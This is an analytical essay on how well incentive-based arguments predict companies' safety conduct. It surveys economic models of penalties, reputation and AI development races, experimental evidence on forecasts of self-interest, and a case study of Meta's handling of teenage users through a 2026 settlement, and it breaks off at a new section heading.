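# How well incentive-based arguments have predicted technology companies' safety conduct

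## What an incentive-based forecast claims and how it can be scored

An incentive-based forecast is a prediction of what a company will do, based on what it stands to gain or lose rather than on what it says or values. People often make such forecasts about safety. For example, a journalist might doubt that a social media company will give up a feature that keeps teenagers online, an engineer might expect a car maker to ship software before testing is complete, and a critic of artificial intelligence (AI) might expect a laboratory to break its safety promises once a rival pulls ahead. The reasoning is usually that safety requires money or time, so the company will cut corners.

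The forecasts concern safety conduct, meaning what a company does to prevent, find, disclose or repair harm from its products, not what it promises. Much of the practical interest in them comes from voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law obliges a company to make. If the forecasts are accurate, a government gains little by collecting such commitments and would do better to change what companies gain and lose.

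Narrow forecasts include only near-term revenue, cost and competitive position, while broad forecasts also include expected penalties, reputation and the ability to hire and keep staff. The two often make opposite predictions. These forecasts draw on four arguments from economics, about penalties, reputation, races and survival.

### Expected penalties

The argument about penalties goes back to Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first printed in 1968 (Becker 1974). On Becker's account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other use. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. If p is the probability of conviction, f the fine and Y the income from the offence, the offender's expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. Someone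 indifferent to risk just compares the gain with p times f.

Becker meant the analysis to cover white-collar offences as well as burglary, and a company with lawyers and accountants can probably estimate p and f better than a burglar can. If the company is indifferent to risk, a 10 percent chance of a $300 million fine deters it as much as a 1 percent chance of a $3 billion fine. Becker reports that in American data on seven felonies, such as robbery and car theft, the probability of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the punishment. That finding may not apply to decisions by company boards.

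The argument has a gap because much unsafe conduct is legal, or was legal when the company chose it, and in those cases the expected penalty is zero.

### Reputation

Customers can stop buying from a company that cheats them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to make a firm keep its promises. To isolate the threat, they assumed that no court enforces any contract. Buyers in their model cannot judge quality before purchase, but they tell each other everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Managers maximise wealth and put no value on honesty. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the present value of the profits it would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed its price down to its costs, it has no future profit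 to lose, so it cheats even though it will lose every customer.

So the reputation argument supports a forecast of good conduct only for companies with healthy margins and repeat customers. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), a working paper that preceded a 1983 journal article, calculates how large those margins must be. A firm with a good name can cut quality to the minimum, charge the old price until buyers notice, and leave the market. To make this unattractive, the price must equal the cost of the good product plus the one-period interest rate times the saving from making the worst product the law allows. If the safe version costs $100 to make, the legal minimum costs $80 and the interest rate is 5 percent, the price must be $101.

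Interest aside, r is also effectively higher when customers buy rarely, when quality takes long to show and when buyers revise their opinions slowly. The same is true when buyers may fail to detect an attribute even after purchase, and Shapiro's example is safety features. If buyers miss the true quality nine times in ten, the premium has to be ten times as large, and the price rises to $110. This weakens the case for relying on reputation to keep products safe. A braking flaw that appears once in a million miles may lose a company no customers for years, while a poor phone screen loses them within a week.

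Shapiro also found that a higher legal minimum lowers the premium, because it leaves less to gain from milking. Regulation therefore makes reputation more effective, so when a regulated company behaves well, it is hard to tell which of the two caused it.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a company discovers a flaw in its product that would cost $100 million to repair. If it does nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that a regulator finds out and fines it $300 million. A narrow forecaster, who considers only the cost of the repair, predicts that the company will skip it. Including the fine doesn't change the prediction, because the expected fine is only $30 million. Now suppose that discovery would also cost the company $1 billion in sales. Skipping the repair then has an expected cost of $130 million, so a broad forecaster, who counts both the fine and the lost sales, predicts that the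 company will make the repair.

| What the forecaster counts against skipping the repair | Expected cost of skipping | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Skip it |
| 10% chance of a $300 million fine | $30 million | Skip it |
| 10% chance of the fine and $1 billion in lost sales | $130 million | Fix it |
| 10% chance of the fine and $600 million in lost sales | $90 million | Skip it |
| 7% chance of the fine and $1 billion in lost sales | $91 million | Skip it |

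With a 10 percent chance of detection, the forecast reverses if lost sales exceed $700 million. Engineers can estimate the cost of the repair, and earlier cases give some idea of the fine, but lost sales are harder to estimate because they depend on how many customers will hear of the flaw, how many will mind, and whether they can switch to another product. A forecaster who estimates the loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion can't yet predict what the company will do, because that range includes amounts on both sides of $700 million. Economists have measured the reputational penalty in past cases, meaning the loss in sales or share value beyond fines, damages and repair costs, but an average of those cases is only a rough guide to the next one.

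The company's decision also depends on when discovery would happen. If discovery is three years away and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the $130 million is worth about $98 million today, and the company skips the repair after all.

### Races

A race gives a company a reason to hurry that is unrelated to fines or customers. In a race model, rivals compete to be first, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example for AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a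 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When μ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chosen safety level from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

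That is the familiar forecast that more rivals mean less safety, but it does not hold throughout the model. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. Under the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive, with e at one half and μ at 1, the danger still rises from 56 to 72 percent as the number of teams grows from two to five. With μ at 6, where skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, the danger falls from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

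*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a newer paper largely from the University of Chicago, models firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

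Competition in a race can distort what companies disclose as well as what they spend. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories fear losing their place, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Each also has reason to suspect the other of exaggerating its warnings.

These results are deductions about hypothetical firms, and they depend heavily on the numbers assumed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to cover the last stretch to superhuman research ability, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, the calculation is not evidence that real companies race.

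*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their capabilities while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader has reason to pause. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and self-interest alone does not determine which occurs. A forecaster who cites "race dynamics" without estimating the danger as the companies see it could therefore defend a forecast of either racing or restraint.

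### Survival of the profitable

Incentive-based forecasts assume that executives care about profit, and some plainly care about other things. The usual reply is the selection argument, which holds that competition removes companies that do not maximise profit, so the survivors behave as profit maximisers whatever their founders intended.

Economists usually trace the argument to Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving the next day, without knowing anything about their plans. In the strong version of the argument, given by the online economics library Econlib, the companies that survive are those whose managers, by luck or design, came close to maximising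 profits. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, mainstream economists cherish it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits.

Alchian's own claim was weaker. A firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be performing poorly. A company with a comfortable lead can therefore overspend on safety for years. Alchian also says that the prediction concerns the make-up of a population of firms and need not hold for any particular firm. This matters for frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability available, because there are only a handful of them and most are young. The selection argument gives some reason to expect careful companies to lose ground over decades in a crowded industry, but very little reason to expect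 a particular company to break a particular promise soon.

### Explanations that fit everything

Together, the four arguments can explain almost any conduct. A company that skips the repair was saving $100 million or worried about a rival, and one that makes the repair was protecting its reputation. They can also explain calls for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita suggests to UChicago Harris that AI firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That may well be right, but if the same firms had lobbied against all regulation, self-interest would have explained that even more easily.

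The economist Amartya Sen attacked this habit of thought in the 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, sum up what the person thinks is right, and describe what the person does. Sen called the result "definitional egoism", according to *Rational fools*, a summary of the essay. If whatever people choose counts as their interest, they are self-interested as long as they choose consistently, and no single choice can refute the claim that they are.

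Thomas Babington Macaulay made this complaint about the philosopher James Mill in an 1829 review, collected in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*. Mill had argued from human nature that an absolute king will take whatever he can from his subjects, but he conceded that Denmark's absolute monarchy governed as well as any state in Europe. He treated the mixed record of absolute monarchies as a reason to trust his deduction. Macaulay replied that if the fact about Denmark is certain, the theory is false and needs correcting from a larger stock of facts. Someone who sees that a company spent heavily on safety and concludes that the spending must have been profitable reasons as Mill did.

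### Fixing the forecast before the outcome

The solution is to decide what counts as a successful forecast before looking at what happened, so each case gets two scores, one for the narrow forecast and one for the broad. If a company makes an expensive repair that no rival or regulator forced on it, the narrow forecast has failed, and citing reputation afterwards doesn't change that score. The broad forecast may have succeeded, provided that someone could have estimated the reputational stake at the time.

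It also matters when a forecast was published. A dated forecast is one that a named author published before the conduct it concerns. Gan's paper contains one about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In November, Gan predicted from the race model that it would not slow the companies down, and anyone can check that prediction in a year or two. Where no forecast is known to have been published in advance, the best substitute is a reconstructed forecast, which is what incentive analysis would have predicted, worked out after the event. It deserves less weight because the person reconstructing it already knows what happened. Alchian noticed the same weakness in judgements of business success. In his example, travellers who happened to take the road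 with petrol would later be considered wise and foresighted.

An incentive-based forecast should also be more accurate than two simple rules that ignore incentives: "the company will do what it promised" and "it will do what it did last year". Suppose a drug company has published its trial results on time for five years, as promised, and does so again. The broad forecast was correct, but so were both rules, so this case doesn't show that analyzing incentives improved the prediction. Testing that requires cases where the forecast and the rules predict different outcomes.

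Four verdicts are possible:

- **Hit:** the company did what the forecast implied, within the period the forecast covered.
- **Miss:** the company did something the forecast ruled out.
- **Partly right:** the forecast was correct about some of the conduct and wrong about the rest, or had the direction right and the size or timing badly wrong.
- **Unscorable:** the forecast did not commit to any particular conduct, the facts are not public, or the period has not ended.

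In the example of the $100 million repair, if the company fixes the flaw, that counts as a miss for the narrow forecast and a hit for the broad one. If lost sales can't be estimated more precisely than $400 million to $1.5 billion, the broad forecast can't be scored whatever the company does, because its prediction changes at $700 million, which is within that range. Gan's prediction about the accord can't be scored yet either.

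### Which cases reach the record

The available cases are a skewed sample, which careful scoring does not fix. Scandals leave court files, leaked documents and books, while a company that quietly repairs a flaw leaves very little. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies facing the same choice, 20 skip the repair and 80 make it. If reporters uncover a quarter of the skipped repairs and write about one in forty of the others, the public record holds five bad cases and two good ones. Bad conduct then makes up 71 percent of the recorded cases, when the true share is 20 percent.

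The opposite distortion also occurs, because writers like cases that surprised people. A company that gives up money for safety is surprising, so collections of well-known examples contain too many misses for the narrow forecast. The two distortions need not cancel out. Alchian warned that the survival of long-lived firms proves nothing until one knows how many firms started. Similarly, a count of hits and misses from famous cases cannot show how often companies in general cut corners. Those cases can show which terms in the calculation decided a particular outcome, and whether anyone saw that in advance. Controlled studies provide better evidence about rates, because researchers choose the participants beforehand and record every decision, including the unsurprising ones.

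## How accurate forecasts from self-interest are in controlled studies

Psychologists have tested whether people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In the best-known experiment, which Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published in 1998, participants said whether they would give blood, either unpaid or for $15, and estimated how many of their peers would. According to *startling differences between humans*, an Experimental History essay sceptical of explaining behaviour by incentives, 63 percent of participants said they would give for free and 73 percent for $15, a difference that was not statistically significant. They guessed that only 32 percent of their peers would give for free, and that the money would roughly double that share.

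Participants' guesses about paid donors were fairly close. Their large error was about unpaid donors, since they expected about half of the people willing to donate without pay to refuse. A narrow forecast about safety usually concerns the unpaid case too, because it predicts what a company will do when nobody pays it to be careful.

*Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick, Fillon and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, and the finding held up. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. They also overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would differ over smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

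However, these studies compare guesses with stated intentions, and people can say they would give blood without ever doing so. If participants overstated their own willingness, their low estimate for other people may have been closer to the truth. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, pooled experiments that counted actual donations. They found no reliable effect of incentives, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

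*On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) found a similar error in predictions of what motivates people at work. Heath asked 74 business students in Chicago to rank eight motives for themselves, four of them extrinsic (pay, benefits, job security and praise) and four intrinsic, such as learning new things. The students then predicted the average rankings of their classmates and of managers and customer service staff at Citibank. 22 percent put an extrinsic motive first for themselves, but 85 percent predicted that the service staff would. They expected the staff to rank pay first and learning last, but the staff ranked learning third and pay seventh.

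Heath had offered $10 for accurate predictions. About half the class expected to win it, and 12 percent did. If the students had assumed that everyone shared their own ranking, 62 percent would have won. The Citibank rankings are self-reports too, and someone who ranks pay seventh may still leave for a better salary. Measuring how much money matters therefore requires studies of behaviour.

### Money and effort

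In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid 9,861 online workers a flat $1 to score points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. They divided the workers among 18 versions of the task with different bonuses or encouragements. Workers with no bonus averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and 10 cents raised it to 2,175. The researchers showed these three results to 208 academic experts, who then forecast the other 15.

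| Offer to the worker | Average expert forecast | Actual points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,057 | 2,132 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,657 | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,894 | 1,907 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,997 | 1,918 |
| No bonus, but told that many people had scored over 2,000 | 1,877 | 1,848 |
| A 40-cent gift, whatever the score | 1,709 | 1,602 |

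The experts' largest error was underestimating the effect of money. About 35 percent of them expected a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points to produce less effort than no bonus, reasoning that a trivial payment insults people or spoils their enjoyment. But the bonus increased effort about 70 percent as much as one ten times as large did.

A simple model of self-interest did better. In the model, a worker chooses the effort e that maximises (s + p)e − c(e). Here p is the bonus per point, s is whatever motivates people without a bonus, and c(e) is the burden of effort, which rises ever more steeply as effort increases. DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to the three known results. It predicted 2,116 points for the 4-cent bonus, which was off by 16 points, and 1,893 for the tiny bonus, which was off by 10.

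Without s, the term for motivation other than the bonus, the model would predict that workers with no bonus never press a key. They actually scored 70 percent as high as the best-paid group in the piece-rate versions. A cent for the Red Cross produced about three quarters of the gain that a cent for the worker did. A forecaster who counted only the bonus would therefore have predicted the effect of changing it very well, but very badly underestimated how hard people worked without one.

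In a companion paper, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Experts who were more senior, more cited or had worked on the particular topic were no more accurate than the others. Averaging just five forecasts improved accuracy a great deal.

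Incentives can be just as powerful in a real workplace. The economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), he reports that output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from the same people working faster, and the rest from changes in who joined and stayed. Economic theory predicts both effects. The conditions were favourable, since anyone could count windscreens and the company could trace a bad installation to the person responsible. Safety work rarely has either feature, because prevented accidents are hard to count and harm may appear years after the decision that caused it.

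### Disputes between several parties

In the key-pressing task, each worker decided alone. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, studied outcomes that depended on several people with different aims. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he gave forecasters descriptions of six real disputes, each with a list of possible decisions. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts. Other participants, mostly students, either used their own judgement or played the parties in a group, whose decision counted as the forecast. The game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, people using unaided judgement 28 percent and role-players 64 percent, compared with 27 percent expected from picking at random.

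Some game theorists objected that the disputes did not suit their methods. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had favoured in published work, and dropped Panalba, in which the parties did not interact. Across these eight disputes, game theorists and novices were each right in 31 percent of their forecasts, compared with 62 percent for role-players and 28 percent for chance. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all nine disputes, using the 2002 figures for Panalba.

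| Dispute | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and owners over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposing to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company board deciding on new plants (Zenith) | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
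| Employee contesting a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Drug company with a harmful product (Panalba) | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |

These results are weaker evidence against reasoning from interests than they seem. Green tested how game theorists forecast when sent a problem, and many of them used little game theory. Five economics students read the forecasters' descriptions of their methods and rated their use of game theory from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. The forecasters, who were volunteers, also spent only about 40 minutes on each dispute. However, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a published comment on the 2002 study, argues that the study's design favoured the game theorists and that their small lead over unaided judgement may therefore not be real.

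Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University (not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who modelled the AGI race), makes the strongest claim that forecasts from self-interest are accurate. He built a computer model of political bargaining and says that about 90 percent of its forecasts have been correct. Experts on a dispute supply three numbers for each party: the outcome it wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has. The model then simulates rounds of offers and threats until the parties settle.

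The figure has some outside support. Stanley Feder, who worked with a version of the model at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported in a declassified article, *Factions and Policon*, that about 90 percent of its forecasts were accurate. But he gave about the same figure for the agency's ordinary analyses, so the questions may have been fairly easy. He reported that the model was more precise, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often as the ordinary analyses did.

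Critics point out that no complete public list of the forecasts and outcomes exists, and that the experts who supply the numbers may deserve most of the credit. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues ran rival models on the same European legislation. A weighted average of the parties' initial positions did at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models. In 2001, Green wrote to 474 addresses of game theorists to ask whether game theory predicts real conflicts, and none of the 18 replies contained substantive evidence.

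Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it does not show that narrow forecasts are accurate. The model uses reports of what each party wants from people who know that party, so a chief executive's concern for safety is included. A narrow forecaster instead infers what each party wants from the profits.

### From people to companies

A company might be more self-interested than the people in these experiments. Shareholders can replace managers who give money away, and according to the selection argument, competitors may drive generous companies out of the market. Directors may also feel obliged to act more selfishly for the company than they would for themselves.

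Upjohn, which made the antibiotic Panalba, had options ranging from recalling the drug immediately to selling it while fighting a ban. It kept selling and fought the ban. Game theorists forecast this decision correctly 84 percent of the time, their best result in any of the disputes. Students playing the directors made the same choice in 76 percent of groups, although only 34 percent of outside judges expected it. People can therefore underestimate how selfishly a board will act, even if they overestimate the selfishness of their peers.

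Green cites an explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people behave selfishly in anonymous dealings but quite differently when they face each other. Upjohn's customers were strangers to its directors, and most people whom an unsafe product might hurt are strangers to the directors of the company that makes it. But Panalba is only one case, and real boards seldom get such a clear choice. J. Scott Armstrong, the marketing professor who wrote the description, invented details to make it obvious how extreme the case was.

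Green based the Zenith dispute on a documentary about British Steel, whose managers had conflicting interests in an investment decision. Most of the game theorists (56 percent) predicted that the board would buy no new plants, but it bought two. Knowing what would profit the company was not enough to predict the decision, because it also depended on which managers prevailed. Safety decisions often divide companies similarly, for example when engineers want more tests but the sales department has promised a launch date.

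People in the industry can misjudge companies too. In 1999 New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, and Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the new companies in trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they believed companies would behave that they ignored the exercise. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is a single anecdote, and Green also cites a study of price competition between electricity generators in which game-theory models explained events better than models without strategy. However, price competition is well suited to game-theory models because every company sees prices and responds to them repeatedly.

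### A starting estimate

A forecaster should start from what similar companies have done. In the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green found that experts who worked systematically from similar past cases predicted decisions better than chance, while game theorists and experts using unaided judgement did not.

Green's figures also give an idea of how far an argument from incentives should move that estimate. In the 2002 study, the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 27 to 73 for a random pick and 37 to 63 for a game theorist's, about 1.6 times as good. Over the eight disputes in the 2005 paper, the game theorists' odds were only about 1.15 times as good as those of a random pick. Suppose past cases give a 30 percent chance that a company will break a safety promise, and an analyst then argues that breaking it would serve the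 company's interests. Multiplying the odds of a breach by 1.15 or 1.6 raises the chance to 33 or 40 percent. The calculation is rough because it assumes that company promises are about as predictable as Green's disputes, but it suggests that such an argument alone should rarely turn an unlikely breach into a probable one.

A larger adjustment makes sense when the case resembles Panalba or the windscreen company: the gain is large and immediate, the managers agree, and they will never meet the victims. The same 30 percent would become 90 at Panalba's success rate, but one deliberately extreme case cannot justify that much confidence. The adjustment should be smaller when managers disagree or when the company has been careful for years without financial reward, just as the key-pressers were careful without a bonus.

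## Meta and the safety of young users, 2017 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. The longer people stay on its apps, the more ads it can show them. Its treatment of teenagers is a useful test of incentive-based forecasts because critics published their forecasts early, and leaks and lawsuits later exposed the company's own estimates of what safety measures would cost.

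### What the critics predicted

In 1998, before Facebook existed, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over the people searching. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci applied similar reasoning to Facebook in a 2015 New York Times column, "Mark Zuckerberg, Let Me Pay for Facebook", arguing that a company paid by advertisers has an interest in manipulating people's attention instead of letting them connect as they wish.

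Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, added competition to the argument in a TED talk in April 2017. He said that all platforms compete for the same limited attention, so when one starts playing the next video automatically, its rivals have to follow. In her own TED talk that September, Tufekci accepted that the people running Facebook and Google meant well, but said that the companies' business models mattered more than those people's intentions.

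Neither critic gave dates or amounts, so their forecasts are too vague to score as they stand. A fair version is that a company funded by advertising will reject, delay or weaken any protective measure that would noticeably reduce the number of people who use its platform or the time they spend on it, whatever its executives say. This narrow forecast fails if a company accepts a noticeable drop in use without being forced to.

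### Fewer videos, more comments

The forecast seemed to fail almost at once. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and the company's shares fell more than 4 percent the next day. Three weeks later he reported that an earlier change, to show fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

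The Wall Street Journal gave a less flattering account in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before leaving. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new ranking system was partly meant to reverse that decline. It gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook therefore gave up some passive viewing for activity it considered more important to its future.

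Angry posts attract many comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the new system was promoting them. In 2019 data scientists proposed removing the part of the formula that boosted posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook removed it for posts about health and civic matters. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of interactions. Facebook told the Journal that any ranking system can promote some harmful posts, and that its own had not caused the world's divisions.

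Facebook sacrificed viewing time when it reduced viral videos, although its revenue still grew by 47 percent that quarter. The 2020 decision fits Harris and Tufekci's arguments much better, because the company knew of a safer formula and used it only where the drawbacks were acceptable.

### Instagram's research and teenagers' accounts

Haugen's documents also included Instagram's research on teenagers. One slide from 2019 said that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure described girls who already had such problems, and that for 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, girls who had the difficulty were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both figures come from teenagers' own reports, so neither shows what Instagram caused.

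An experiment would be better evidence, and Meta began one in 2020 called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Plaintiffs in the American litigation over social media and young people allege that Meta then hid proof of harm. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed.

In a brief that became public in November 2025, the same plaintiffs, among them many school districts, gave the most detailed account of a safety decision and its expected effect on user numbers. They allege that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily find and contact them, and that staff in the legal, policy, communications and well-being teams agreed. The growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly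 teenage users a year, and Meta did not make the change. According to the plaintiffs, the company knew that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

In July 2021 Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16. It extended the setting to everyone under 18 in September 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts, a version of the app with stricter settings. Meta's reasons for waiting are disputed. The plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and Meta accuses them of quoting selectively and ignoring a decade of safety work. An estimate from the growth team shows that Meta had calculated how much the change would reduce growth, but it doesn't prove that this caused the delay. A forecaster who had that estimate and considered only Meta's commercial incentives would have predicted the delay.

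Two smaller decisions support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Instagram had tested hiding the number of likes on posts, and in May 2021 it made this an option instead of the default. The tests had not found an improvement in well-being, which is a legitimate reason for leaving the counts visible. But an internal presentation recommended a launch because the press and parents would see it as a sign that the company cared, so reputation influenced what Instagram offered. State attorneys general also allege that in 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a proposed ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, writing that people wanted them and that he had seen no data showing harm.

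### Fines against revenue

The most explicit comparison of revenue with penalties concerns scam advertising, which harms users of all ages. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, and it expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to one document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, a comparison that closely matches economists' expected-penalty calculation.

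The documents also described limits on enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent likelihood of fraud, and charged more to advertisers it suspected but did not ban. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta did plan to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods, from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027.

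Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. It said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that higher prices were meant to deter scammers, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. If that last figure is right, Meta was doing more than the documents suggest. Still, because Meta compared fines with revenue in writing, forecasters have good reason to make the same comparison when predicting its conduct.

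### The trials and settlement of 2026

Court rulings made Meta's conduct more expensive in 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million against them. In August, the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month, according to a timeline in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

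A larger case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023 for designing features that kept children on its apps and misleading the public about the risks. Their investigation had followed the 2021 press reports (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). When the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, they accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, when very few teenagers used it (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

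Zuckerberg never had to testify, because Meta announced a settlement on 26 August. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and provides for payments of up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, so some reports give a total of $18 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

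The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 am, which also needs a parent to lift it
- no display of the number of likes or reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
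- an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's records and staff

The terms on likes and filters reverse the decisions Meta made in 2020 and 2021. However, messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour limit, according to PPC Land. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. ABC News reported in *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) that Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that personalised recommendations remain on by default.

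The court approved the settlement on the day Meta announced it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first questioned the lawyers about the details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement took effect on 27 August, but most of the product changes, including the time limit and the night block, are not due until late February 2027. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce reminders after 60 and 90 minutes of use and to offer teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations. The auditor's first public summary is more than a year away, so it is too early to say how well Meta will keep to the limits it has accepted.

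### Why Meta wants its rivals to sign

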